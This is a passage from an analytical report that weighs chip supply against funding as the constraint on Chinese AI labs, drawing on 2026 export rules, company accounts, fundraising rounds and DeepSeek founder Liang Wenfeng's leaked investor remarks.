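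The companies also have reasons to stress the rule. Blaming a foreign government for a late model is easier than admitting to bad management or a failed training run, and complaints about a shortage help justify spending on domestic chips. But a listed company that warns investors of delays risks a fall in its share price, so Lau's admission is more credible than an anonymous remark. People who speak anonymously about Moonshot may want sympathy from Beijing or want Washington to believe that the rule works, so their claims deserve less weight until Moonshot misses a release.

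GLM-5.5 was already late before the rule took effect, so its original delay is not evidence about overseas rentals. Other changes came at the same time as the rule. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips, which will make smuggling harder. If Chinese labs slow down in 2027, it will be difficult to tell how much of the slowdown came from lost rentals, reduced smuggling or the end of distillation. None of these changes directly reduced the labs' budgets, so this uncertainty matters less for the question of chips or money. But blocking distillation takes away training data rather than chips, so it could make a lab look short of chips when it was short of data.

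The trade might also move to another country. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, told Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Moonshot is looking in Europe. The limit of 12 million TPP applies in Europe too, although data centres there do not need the extra licence for ordinary shipments that Malaysian ones now do. A large rental through a middleman would therefore have to be licensed or concealed. Commerce has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or the blacklist, according to The Vanguard USA. If the trade does move, labs will probably pay more, because the middlemen will want a margin for the risk. Money would then help a lab get round part of the limit, as it did for the hypothetical lab with $550 million.

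The rule may also change, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January and can still revise it. WilmerHale notes that the rule appears to claim wider powers than BIS has used before. The firm also reads the announcement's statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting as a sign that the government was divided. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* found several drafting errors and concluded that officials had rushed the rule.

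For about three years before the rule, Chinese labs could rent chips abroad without a US licence, so export controls alone cannot explain why the independent labs did not rent far more. Part of the reason is that chips were scarce everywhere, and some operators may have worried about the 2025 warning, but cost must have mattered too. At $2.74 an hour, the larger frontier run would cost about $950 million in rent, nearly as much as Z.ai and MiniMax together raised in their share sales in January 2026. Even with unlimited access to foreign data centres, neither company could have paid for such a run without spending most of its money or raising much more.

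The rule matters most to an independent lab that can spend more than about $18 million a year at one site but much less than $950 million on one run. Moonshot's abandoned deal was in that range. It would have bought roughly ten times the limit for a year, and Moonshot now needs someone else to obtain a licence before it can rent that much outside the United States.

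## What the company accounts show about money

In September 2026 Rhodium Group published a study by Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright of how Chinese AI companies pay for their chips and data centres. It covers 13 companies: the hyperscalers Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu; Huawei and the three state telecom operators; the independent labs Z.ai and MiniMax; and four companies that run data centres for others.

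Rhodium describes all 13 companies as listed, though Huawei has no publicly traded shares. ByteDance is not among the 13, but its new spending plan adds more to Rhodium's forecast for this year than any other company's. Because ByteDance is unlisted, outsiders know less about its finances than about those of the other companies in the forecast.

### Spending and cash at the largest companies

Rhodium expects Chinese AI capex to reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) this year and to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. It puts American data-centre investment at around $800 billion this year, so China's total is about 17% of America's. Bloomberg's estimate for China's leading internet companies, reported in World Journal's *中美科技巨頭AI投資風格大不同*, is lower, at close to $66 billion, or 9% of the $740 billion that American tech companies may spend. Rhodium's total is higher at least partly because it includes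 the telecom operators.

Dollar totals are a rough guide to computing power. Land, labour and some equipment cost less in China, according to Hindustan Times, but the newest Nvidia servers cost several times as much there as in the United States.

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in the whole of 2025 to minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Much of the fall came from about 51 billion yuan that Tencent paid in advance for AI-related purchases in the second quarter, almost as much as its capex of 59 billion yuan. Without those payments, the three companies' combined free cash flow would have been about 35 billion yuan. A company short of cash tries to pay late, so Tencent's early payments suggest that it worried more about getting supplies than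 about running out of money.

American companies are under similar pressure. The table uses Rhodium's figures, with yuan converted at the report's exchange rate. For the United States, model revenue covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, and cash flow covers Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI capex in 2026 | $139 billion | about $800 billion |
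| Yearly model revenue | $10.7 billion | $105 billion |
| Model revenue as a share of capex | 8% | 13% |
| Hyperscalers' free cash flow, 2025 | $25 billion | $191 billion |
| Hyperscalers' free cash flow, first half of 2026 | –$2 billion | $14 billion |

Wright thinks the mismatch between revenue and spending is worse in China, and the table supports him. But the gap between 8% and 13% is much smaller than the tenfold revenue gap that most reports of the study lead with, because Chinese companies also spend far less. The American percentage would be higher if it included Google's model revenue. Neither country's revenue comes close to paying for the data centres, although these will last for several years and are also used for other work, such as ranking videos.

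Model revenue also leaves out much of what AI earns for the hyperscalers. Tencent's advertising revenue rose 22% to 43.6 billion yuan in the second quarter, and the company credits AI with making its ads more effective. *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账* (2026), the Chinese business site Huxiu's digest of the Rhodium report, gives this figure and some less encouraging ones. About 57% of the big cloud companies' revenue in 2025 depended on Chinese consumers, who are spending cautiously. Adjusted profit at Alibaba's e-commerce division fell 44% in its last financial year, mainly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan. Alibaba's new AI applications division lost 14 billion yuan in one quarter on revenue of 3 billion.

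### Borrowing

A company whose free cash flow turns negative has to use its savings, sell shares or borrow. American hyperscalers mostly issue bonds. The five in the table took on $163 billion of net debt in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. Rhodium finds that Chinese companies have not yet turned to bonds and rely on bank loans and share sales. According to Huxiu, Rhodium's explanation is partly that banks ask for less disclosure and like to lend against data centres.

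The companies' choices vary more than this suggests. A former finance chief quoted in World Journal said that ByteDance took a syndicated loan, a loan shared among many banks, because it is unlisted and its owners want to keep control. Alibaba already had a lot of debt, so selling shares became an option. Tencent had unused permission to issue bonds, and it preferred debt, which does not dilute its shareholders.

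The largest companies can borrow cheaply. Tencent's long-term yuan loans had a median interest rate of 2.8% in 2025, while the five American hyperscalers paid about 4.4% on their long-term bonds. Interest rates are generally lower in China, so this doesn't show that lenders trust Tencent more than Microsoft. But banks have been willing to lend to Chinese companies that are spending heavily on AI. In September, ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion outside mainland China from about 30 banks, a fifth of Rhodium's forecast for China's total AI capex this year.

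Smaller data-centre operators borrow on worse terms. More than half of the new computing centres in the first half of 2026 involved finance leases, in which a leasing company buys the equipment and the operator pays for it over time. One company in Sichuan sold its GPUs to leasing companies and rented them back to raise money to buy more. Its bankruptcy caused losses at 15 leasing companies in the second quarter, according to Huxiu. Labs that rent from such operators could lose capacity if leasing companies stop lending, even if chips are available.

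### Tencent's missing spending in 2025

Tencent's capex rose briefly at the end of 2024 and then drifted down in 2025, which Rhodium attributes to the chip shortage. Tencent could borrow at under 3% that year, and the three hyperscalers together had 170 billion yuan left after capital spending. In 2026 SMIC delivered more chips, and Tencent's payments rose quickly. Tencent had good access to money in both years, but its spending changed with its access to chips. It may also have held back in 2025 because it was unsure of demand, and companies have reasons to blame shortages instead. But weak demand would not explain why it then paid 51 billion yuan in advance.

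In an August 2026 article that Hindustan Times republished, The Economist made a broader version of this argument, saying that Chinese companies had plenty of capital but faced "a dearth of things on which to spend it". Its main example was Alibaba, which planned to invest $53 billion in AI between 2026 and 2028. The Economist doubted that Alibaba could spend even that much, because American sanctions had forced the company to replace TSMC with Chinese chipmakers.

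That example now looks too pessimistic. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan ($31 billion) on capital expenditure in the first half of 2026, more than expected at the start of the year. The Economist's argument describes 2025 better than 2026, at least until the November rule, and it fits the hyperscalers better than the independent labs.

### Why Chinese models earn so little

Analysts usually measure AI companies' income by annual recurring revenue, the latest month's income from subscriptions and regular customers multiplied by twelve. On this measure, ByteDance earns about $4 billion from AI, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Moonshot $1 billion, MiniMax $800 million and DeepSeek $500 million. Z.ai reached $1.6 billion in August, 20 times its January figure, according to Expansión. Because some of these companies are growing so fast, any total that includes them goes out of date within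 months.

Revenue is low even though people in China use AI heavily. Chinese models processed 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from 100 billion in early 2024. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 200 million daily users but earns less than a million yuan a day, or about half a Chinese cent per user, mostly from shopping commissions. Douyin, ByteDance's video app, has roughly four times as many users and earns an estimated billion yuan a day from advertising. So almost all of ByteDance's $4 billion must come from other products, such as the model access that its cloud division sells to businesses.

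AI Proem's *Part II*, an essay based on conversations with people in the industry, blames the habits of the Chinese software market. Large platforms give away good products to win users, as ByteDance and Alibaba did with office software similar to Slack. A startup that charges for a chatbot has to compete with a free one from a company that earns its money elsewhere. Chinese models also cost a fraction of what American ones do for the same task. The price war affects cloud computing too. Alibaba's cloud division had an adjusted profit margin of 10% in the first half of 2026, against 39% for Amazon's and 34% for Google's.

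Chip shortages also hold revenue down. AI Proem heard from anonymous sources that Z.ai started charging for its model on a coding platform because free users had overloaded its servers, and that ByteDance paid penalties to suppliers to get GPUs already promised to other companies. Price increases since then also suggest that demand exceeds capacity. Most labs and cloud providers have raised prices this year. DeepSeek announced increases of up to fourfold in August, according to Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*, and now charges more at peak times.

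Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service, has fallen at the two listed labs even as their revenue has grown. Z.ai's fell from 41% in 2025 to 26% in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax's from 25% to 18%. Rising GPU rents may be part of the reason. If Z.ai kept 26% of $1.6 billion a year, it would have about $420 million for research, salaries and everything else, less than half the $950 million in rent for the larger frontier run discussed earlier. DeepSeek reportedly keeps 83% of what it earns from selling access to its models, so low prices alone do not rule out a high margin.

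### What open weights cost a lab

Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run the model and sell access to it without paying Z.ai. According to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*, Z.ai's list price for the model was about a tenth of its price for the larger GLM-5.3. By 12 October, ModelIndex.ai's *GLM 5.3 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 35 providers of the model. The next table compares Z.ai with three of them. Its last column gives the cost, without discounts for repeated text, of sending the model 10 million tokens and getting 1 million back, a plausible mix for a coding assistant.

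| Provider | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (list price) | $0.15 | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| OpenInference | $0.032 | $1.20 | $1.52 |
| Sail Research | $0.045 | $0.60 | $1.05 |
| Relace | $0.04 | $0.50 | $0.90 |

Relace charges less than half of Z.ai's price to run the model, and Z.ai earns nothing from it. OpenInference and Sail Research compress the model's parameters to 4 bits, which saves memory but can make answers worse, so some customers may still prefer the original.

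Even without rivals, the model would not have earned much. Before the launch, Z.ai tested it anonymously on two overseas platforms, where it processed 62 trillion tokens and topped the usage charts for the week. That use would be worth about $11 million at Z.ai's list price and the same ten-to-one mix.

A lab loses less business by releasing open weights when its own chips are fully occupied than when it has spare capacity, because outside hosts then serve customers it would have had to turn away. Z.ai said it served GLM-5.3-Flash entirely from more than 100,000 Chinese chips, at a cost per token similar to that of mainstream Nvidia GPUs. If that is true, its service was large enough to lose significant business to cheaper hosts.

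Moonshot is negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from services based on Kimi K3. It can ask for this because K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too large for most companies to run themselves. The talks are at an early stage, and the companies have not agreed on how to verify token counts. Rhodium warns, according to Huxiu, that such deals with Chinese clouds would only move existing revenue from one Chinese company to another. New money would have to come from abroad, which already provides more than half of Moonshot's revenue and 61% of MiniMax's.

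### Listings and private rounds

Independent labs have little cash flow and few assets that a bank could seize, so they raise money mainly by selling shares. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) from private rounds, stock-market listings and later share sales.

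Z.ai listed in Hong Kong on 8 January. MiniMax listed a day later, and its shares more than doubled that day. Z.ai's market value reached $137 billion after it released GLM-5.2 in June, then fell to about $80 billion by August, still ten times its value at listing. At $80 billion, Z.ai could sell new shares worth 2% of the company to raise $1.6 billion, as much as a year's revenue at the August rate. Moonshot's valuation rose from $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August.

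DeepSeek closed its first outside round in June, raising $7 billion (roughly 50 billion yuan). Its backers included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a national AI fund, as Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. DeepSeek began a second round within weeks and suspended it in July, partly because Liang was annoyed that his remarks to investors had appeared online. When talks resumed, investors offered more than DeepSeek had asked for. It raised its target from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and finished with about 100 billion ($15 billion), according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.

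At October's rental prices, $15 billion would pay for about 16 training runs of the larger frontier size, or about three whole projects if the final run takes a fifth of a project's total compute. DeepSeek would also have to pay for staff and for serving its users. Still, money is now a much weaker limit on DeepSeek than it was in May, when Liang told investors that the company couldn't afford to train the largest models.

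Some of the money will go on Chinese chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's best accelerators at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding*. If these are Ascend 950DTs, the order equals half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A lab that wants that much of one supplier's output may have to wait for deliveries even if it has the cash. Fewer of these chips would also be left for other Chinese buyers.

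American labs can still raise far more than Chinese ones. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Global Neighbours' *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*, a copy of a story by the Chinese business magazine Caixin. That is more than four times what the four Chinese labs raised in the first eight months of the year.

### The $12.4 billion figure

Many articles support the funding case by comparing private AI investment in 2025, which was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. Stan repeats both numbers, which come from the *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). According to Quartz, the report says the Chinese figure significantly understates the country's total spending because it leaves out government guidance funds, which invest public money in companies.

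CICC, a Chinese state-backed investment bank, separately counted venture capital alone and found an even wider gap. It put American venture investment in AI at $175 billion in 2025 and China's at $6 billion, according to The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026). That ratio of 29 to 1 is similar to the 23 to 1 in the other count, though the two cover different kinds of investment.

Both describe 2025, and fundraising has changed greatly since. The $27 billion that four Chinese labs raised by August 2026 is more than twice the $12.4 billion Stanford reports for the whole country in 2025, though it includes stock-market sales, which Stanford may not count as private investment. Neither count includes what Alibaba or ByteDance spends from its own cash flow and loans. Stanford's figure is therefore good evidence that independent labs were short of money in 2025, but not a reliable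 guide to 2026 or to the hyperscalers.

### How far state money reaches

Since 2023, government guidance funds and investment platforms have provided 47% of equity investment in Chinese AI chips and servers, and banks, most of them state-owned, another 14%. Private investors still provide most of the money for models and applications. Huxiu explains that a chip factory can serve as collateral, while a model developer's main asset is a few hundred researchers. The German research institute MERICS also found, in *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, that Beijing gives its heaviest support to semiconductors.

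DeepSeek is a partial exception. A national AI fund invested in its first round, and the third phase of China's main chip fund was invited to join the financing, according to Caixin Global's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026). Caixin also finds that most of the new money in Chinese private funds comes from state-backed investors, so some public money may reach labs through funds that look private. Even so, officials who want measurable returns have more reason to back a famous lab than a struggling one.

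State spending on chips also helps the labs indirectly if it raises SMIC's or CXMT's output, because the labs can then buy more chips with the same budget. If Beijing thought money was the labs' main problem, it would probably give them more of it directly, though it also has military and industrial reasons to want domestic chips.

### The fall in share prices

The STAR 50, an index of leading technology companies in Shanghai, rose about 75% between April and June, according to The Business Times' *Chinese stocks turn biggest losers as global AI trade stumbles*. It then fell 43% between late July and 20 November, according to Stan, which roughly cancelled the spring rally. Prices could still fall a long way, because in late October the index stood at around 100 times its companies' earnings over the past year, against about 30 for the Nasdaq 100, according to Republic World's *In China, the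 AI Bubble Has Already Burst*.

None of the four main independent labs is in the index. Z.ai and MiniMax trade in Hong Kong, while DeepSeek and Moonshot are still private. But DeepSeek and Moonshot both plan to list in early 2027, and their investors hope to sell their shares at a profit afterward. Leonid Mironov, a portfolio manager at Gavekal Capital, told Bloomberg that fundraising would become difficult if the weakness lasted more than six months. Six months from late July is the end of January, shortly before or during the planned listings. DeepSeek's hedge fund also makes its money by trading Chinese shares, though funds can profit from falling prices too.

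So far, the slump has not stopped DeepSeek, the strongest lab, from raising money. It increased its target twice and raised 100 billion yuan after the index had lost nearly 40%. Weaker labs may find it harder. Hong Hao of Lotus Asset Management said the fall would "put a stop" to many companies' plans to list. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Has China's AI bubble burst?* expected some companies to have more trouble raising money but thought state support would continue.

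A long slump may hurt chipmakers first, because they make up much of the index. MetaX and Moore Threads, which design AI chips, have lost about half their value since the summer. CXMT, whose memory is the scarcest part of a Chinese accelerator, went public in July, and its shares had fallen 27% from their peak by October. If such companies can't sell shares to pay for new factories, the labs will face a chip shortage a few years later, unless the state funds make up the difference.

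## What lab leaders say limits them

In July 2024, 暗涌 (Waves), a publication of the Chinese business-news company 36Kr, asked Liang Wenfeng whether DeepSeek planned to raise money. He said it had no short-term plans to do so, and that its problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money.

He was describing a much smaller operation. His hedge fund funded DeepSeek, whose main model at the time, V2, had about 21 billion active parameters. In the same interview he also described an efficiency gap that neither money nor export licences would close. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were worse, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data, so they needed four times the compute for the same result.

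Liang had changed his mind by May 2026. In the investor meeting that month, whose transcript leaked in July, he said that every visible difference from the United States, including the quality of the models and researchers, could be explained by computing resources.

### How far to trust the transcript

Investors vouched for the transcript to 李 and 温, but Liang has not confirmed it. Momentum Works, which publishes analysis of Asia's digital economy, translated part of it into English and warns that the speaker has not confirmed the recording. Software probably produced the Chinese text, because sentences break off and some words make no sense.

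There are reasons to believe the substance anyway. Bloomberg reported that Liang was unhappy with the coverage of his remarks on Nvidia chips and China's lag, according to 윤 (2026), in *인재아닌 자원 격차” ‘딥시크’ 창업자 발언 유출에 모금 중단*. If he had never made the remarks, he would more likely have denied them. The figures are also consistent. Liang said that four of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips do the work of one Nvidia GB300, and he used the same ratio when he counted 16,000 Huawei chips as 4,000 Nvidia ones and 200,000 as 50,000. A misheard digit would probably have made one of these figures inconsistent with the others.

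Chips took up only a small part of the meeting. In *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, Feng (2026) presented restraint and the pursuit of a distant goal as the meeting's main themes. 윤 notes that American media focused on the race between the two countries, while Chinese media wrote more about differences in business culture.

### Twenty thousand chips and twenty billion yuan

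Liang said DeepSeek had about 20,000 H-equivalents, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two, according to 凤凰网科技. He expected large deliveries in the following months, nearly all from Nvidia. Even if he meant H100s, DeepSeek had less than 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total stock.

If most of the chips had just arrived, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 at the start of the year. The new ones came before its first funding round closed in June, so it probably did not need the investors' money to buy them. Momentum Works reports that Liang put up 40% of that 50 billion yuan round, which would be 20 billion yuan. Ten thousand accelerators at $50,000 each would have cost about 3.4 billion yuan. He could have paid for them earlier, though he may have preferred not to spend his own money.

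Liang also told investors that DeepSeek worked with a twentieth of America's compute and was two years behind. He offered this as a simple way to tell the story, moments after putting the lag at 12 to 18 months, or perhaps 6 to 12. Twenty times DeepSeek's stock is 400,000 chips, less than Epoch AI's estimate for xAI alone at the end of 2025. If he was comparing DeepSeek with a leading American lab, a twentieth probably overstated DeepSeek's relative compute.

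His remarks about spending are the strongest evidence for a chip limit. He said that cash in the bank earned about 2% a year, while a chip that served customers paid for itself in ten months, so he wanted to spend the whole funding round on chips as fast as possible. He would have been delighted to spend it all in half a year, but he did not think he could, because there weren't enough chips to buy and prices were high. If DeepSeek managed to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026, he said, its purchasing department would have done extremely well.

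At 6.7 yuan to the dollar, 20 billion yuan is about $3 billion. The next table shows how many chips that buys at different prices. The first price is an assumption for a new accelerator, including its share of server, network and installation costs. The last is the November asking price for a B300 server on Goofish, divided by its eight GPUs.

| Price per accelerator | Accelerators for 20 billion yuan | H100 equivalents, at 2.5 each |
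|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 60,000 | 150,000 |
| $150,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| $375,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |

At the first price, two-fifths of the funding round would have bought three times as many chips as DeepSeek had, and more than seven times the capacity. Liang thought spending even that much would be a feat. Such a lab has more money than it can spend on chips, like the $1 billion lab in the earlier example. But at the last price, the same sum would only have doubled DeepSeek's capacity.

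### What counts as a reasonable price

Liang said several times that he would buy every chip he could get at a reasonable price. A limit like this is always partly about money, because a buyer who ignored the price could outbid someone else, so it matters how much Liang would have been willing to pay.

Liang said DeepSeek would pay "a certain premium" for Nvidia chips. He wasn't worried that Huawei's equivalent of a GB300 system would cost 50% or 100% more than Nvidia's, and said even 200% more would not matter. He told investors to expect an Nvidia chip to last about five years, which is six times the ten-month payback period and the source of his often-quoted "sixfold profit". If the ten months refer to ordinary prices, a chip could cost nearly six times as much and still earn back its price, before counting electricity and staff.

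In practice the room is smaller, because the payback calculation works only if customers use every extra chip. Liang doubted that they would, saying that demand, not compute, would limit sales to businesses with the present generation of AI. Doubling DeepSeek's prices would barely reduce use, and cutting them would barely increase it, 李 and 温 report. By his account, then, DeepSeek was short of compute for training bigger models more than for serving the ones it had. Chips used to train the next model don't pay for themselves in ten months, so a buyer has to treat them as a research expense.

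According to the transcript, Liang said that DeepSeek, unlike the big internet companies, could buy some "non-compliant" cards. He did not explain the term, and it may be a transcription error. If he meant chips sold outside the export rules, DeepSeek was already using the second, more expensive source in the earlier model, where a bigger budget buys more chips.

### "Money is definitely not a problem"

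Liang did say this, but he was explaining that the one interest DeepSeek could not compromise on was keeping its team together, not comparing money with chips. As long as nobody left, he said, the company would certainly reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can. He then said that money was definitely not a problem, and that resources weren't either. Setbacks other than departures, he said, could delay DeepSeek by six months or a year but could not stop it.

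Liang's remark therefore can't support the view that chips matter more than money, because he dismissed both. It does help explain why DeepSeek sold shares when it expected to have trouble spending the proceeds. Liang said the round had greatly reduced the risk of losing people, because staff held many options on the company's shares and the sale had shown what these were worth. For the same reason, DeepSeek's later $15 billion round is weaker evidence of a cash shortage.

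Discussing the gap with the United States, Liang called resources the biggest bottleneck and cited both chips and money. He said that DeepSeek could not buy as many chips in China as he wanted and that its capital investment was far below that of American companies. He added that the problem had basically no solution for now because Huawei's output was limited.

### "We simply can't afford to train the largest models"

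This line is the best-known evidence for the money view. In 凤凰网科技's Chinese text, the verb is 训不起. The ending 不起 means that someone can't bear the burden of an action, whether that burden is financial, as in 买不起 (can't afford to buy), or not, as in 等不起 (can't afford to wait). "Can't afford" is a good translation and is equally ambiguous.

The next sentence in the transcript, which 凤凰网科技 leaves out, makes the financial meaning clearer. Liang said that DeepSeek could not train such a model even if it spent the entire 50 billion yuan, and could not afford to run it if it did. Turning to chips, he estimated that the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters, while Chinese ones had tens of billions. American labs don't publish this figure, so 800 billion is a guess. He said training a model that size would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s, not counting research. A little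 later he softened the claim, saying DeepSeek could force its way through such a run if it insisted, but would have no compute for the experiments that should come first.

Chinese summaries of the meeting include a separate answer, about why DeepSeek's current models are no larger, that seems to point to chips instead. Liang said that the size of the models reflected the resources DeepSeek had, according to *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026) from elsewhere, the first outlet to publish a long set of his remarks. 机构调研记's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) changed "resources" to "existing compute". That is a fair reading, because in the transcript he says just before this that compute stopped DeepSeek from scaling up. Since this was a separate answer, it doesn't correct the English version of the "can't afford" line.

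The next table checks his figures. It assumes 35 trillion tokens, as with LongCat 2.0, and the same rates as the earlier calculations. It also counts a GB300 as 2.5 H100s and assumes that a whole project takes five times the compute of the final run.

| Active parameters | Final run on 20,000 H100s | Whole project on 20,000 H100s | Whole project on 50,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 15 days | 2.5 months | 12 days |
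| 150 billion | 46 days | 7.5 months | 5 weeks |
| 800 billion | 8 months | 3.3 years | 6.5 months |

The results fit what Liang said. DeepSeek had enough chips in May to train models of its current size. He hoped to start training one with about 150 billion active parameters at the end of 2026 or in 2027, which looks feasible with the deliveries he expected. DeepSeek could have trained the largest size only by giving up all other work for eight months, and larger models are usually trained on more text than the table assumes.

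Liang's claim that 50 billion yuan would not be enough is harder to reconcile with the figures. At $50,000 each, 50,000 GB300s cost about 17 billion yuan, a third of the round. The full 50 billion would fall short only if each installed GB300 cost more than a million yuan (about $150,000), or if he was also counting other expenses, such as data and running the finished model.

A price above $150,000 is plausible. The Goofish figures imply about $75,000 per GPU in January 2026 and nearly $375,000 in November, so the price passed $150,000 sometime in between. If it had done so by May, Liang was right that DeepSeek couldn't afford the chips, and the main reason was that a shortage had raised their price. Nobody has published what DeepSeek paid. It is also doubtful that anyone would have sold 50,000 GB300s to a Chinese lab at any price.

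### Limits that neither chips nor money explain

The transcript contains two answers about data labelling, the work of writing and grading the examples from which a model learns, and they are hard to reconcile. In the first, as Momentum Works translates it, Liang said that DeepSeek did not have the capital for as much high-quality labelling as American labs pay for. He said that labelling costs as much in China as in the United States, so DeepSeek labelled the cheaper kinds of data first, and that half of its core researchers were working on labelling.

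Another investor asked whether DeepSeek would spend more on this after the fundraising. Liang said it would, but that DeepSeek was already expanding as fast as it could and was limited by time, not money or cards. He said American labs had started earlier, while Chinese labs had been working on it seriously for only about half a year. He expected Chinese labs to have the problem fairly well under control within a year.

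Both answers could be true if money held DeepSeek back in the past and hiring and training people held it back in May. The second answer is more specific and concerns the period after the fundraising, so labelling is weak evidence that money limits DeepSeek now.

He also said that research on continual learning, the problem he most wanted to solve, needs ideas but very few chips. Continual learning is a model's ability to keep learning as it works, much as a new employee does. He said nobody in the world had found a method that worked, and he compared the search to a lucky dip that anyone could try. This agrees with the earlier finding that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. If the next big advance comes from such an idea, a chip shortage would have less effect on who discovers it than on who can build a large model with it.

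Liang blamed part of the shortage on the number of Chinese developers. In his view, the United States has about three companies building the largest general models, while China has far too many, each with a small share of the country's resources. He expected three or four to survive. A merger or a few closures could give the remaining labs more chips without any change in American rules or total investment, although the chips would still be of several incompatible kinds.

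### How long Liang expects the shortage to last

Liang was optimistic about the software for Chinese chips. DeepSeek was using TileLang, a programming language from a Peking University team, to rewrite the basic routines that AI models run on chips. Liang said that programs written in TileLang lost only 1% or 2% of their speed and could be moved from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. He predicted that within a year everyone would see that software was no longer an obstacle. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips is a reason for caution about that forecast.

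In May Huawei had allotted DeepSeek about 16,000 of its 950 chips, compared with well over 100,000 for the large internet companies. Liang said this was too few to train DeepSeek's next generation of models, and that he was buying them mainly to help Huawei improve its software. He expected production to remain the bottleneck from 2026 through 2028, but found it hard to believe it still would be in five years.

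DeepSeek's position has since improved. The 160,000 Huawei accelerators planned for its Inner Mongolia data centre are ten times the May allotment. By Liang's ratio, they are equivalent to 40,000 GB300s, four-fifths of what he said training alone would take for a model of the largest size. Money from the later funding round probably helped DeepSeek place such a large order, but Huawei also had to agree to supply the chips.

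### Beijing, January 2026

Other lab leaders have said less about causes. People from Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and Z.ai shared a stage in Beijing in January 2026. Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the odds of China taking the lead in AI in the next three to five years at 20% or less, according to Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026). Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening, despite the excitement over Chinese open models.

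Lin said American labs could put a large part of their compute into next-generation research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve existing customers. A lack of cash does not obviously explain this, since he worked for Alibaba, one of China's richest technology companies. But Alibaba could have served fewer customers and done more research, so his complaint also reflects a business decision.

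The forecast gives little evidence about whether chips or money is the limit, because a lab that expected to stay short of money would give the same odds as one that expected to stay short of chips. Tang's warning is also hard to test, because the strongest American models are closed and some remain unreleased for months.

Outsiders who have talked to people in the industry also report mostly on scarce compute. AI Proem heard that ByteDance paid penalties to get GPUs, which suggests that the company had plenty of money but chips were in short supply. Understanding AI's comparison of China's compute with OpenAI's also followed a visit to China. Visitors usually hear what their hosts want to tell them, and can't inspect the hosts' accounts or count their servers.

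### Reasons to blame chips

Chinese executives would benefit from better access to Nvidia chips, and both governments were deciding that winter how many H200s to let through. Public remarks such as those in Beijing may therefore have been partly meant for officials. This explanation fits Liang's meeting with investors much less well, because the host asked participants not to record it or pass on sensitive figures, such as the number of cards, and DeepSeek suspended its next funding round after the leak.

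Liang had reasons to please the investors in the room. His claims that DeepSeek's staff were as good as America's, that chips paid for themselves in ten months and that open models cost it no revenue were all good news for shareholders, so they deserve some skepticism. His complaint that DeepSeek invested far less than its American rivals could also encourage investors to give more. But it was not in his interest to say that he would struggle to spend even 20 billion yuan in a year. He was reportedly putting that much into the round himself, so investors might have asked why he needed their money. That makes the remark more credible than most of the others, though a cautious founder may still set a target low enough for his purchasing department to beat.

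Chip shortages are also a convenient excuse for late or weak models, both for Liang and for Tencent and Alibaba, which gave their warnings in November. The excuse is especially useful to Liang because he regards keeping his researchers as the one thing DeepSeek cannot do without, and telling them that only hardware separates them from OpenAI's engineers is good for morale. His 2024 estimate was less flattering to them, since it said that worse methods and data made Chinese labs use four times the compute. DeepSeek has cut its computing costs a great deal since then, so part of that gap has probably closed, but he gave investors no figures to show that all of it had.

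## Why Chinese labs build models that are cheap to run

The design of an open-weight model is harder to misrepresent than what executives tell investors, because anyone can download the parameters and count them. The labs' technical reports also show where their engineers worked hardest to save computing resources. In DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the longest part of the architecture chapter describes a more efficient way to handle long texts, and the next chapter is about getting more speed out of the chips.

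### Where the cost of an answer comes from

A model answers in two stages. During prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once. During decoding, they generate the answer one token at a time, and each new token needs another pass through the model.

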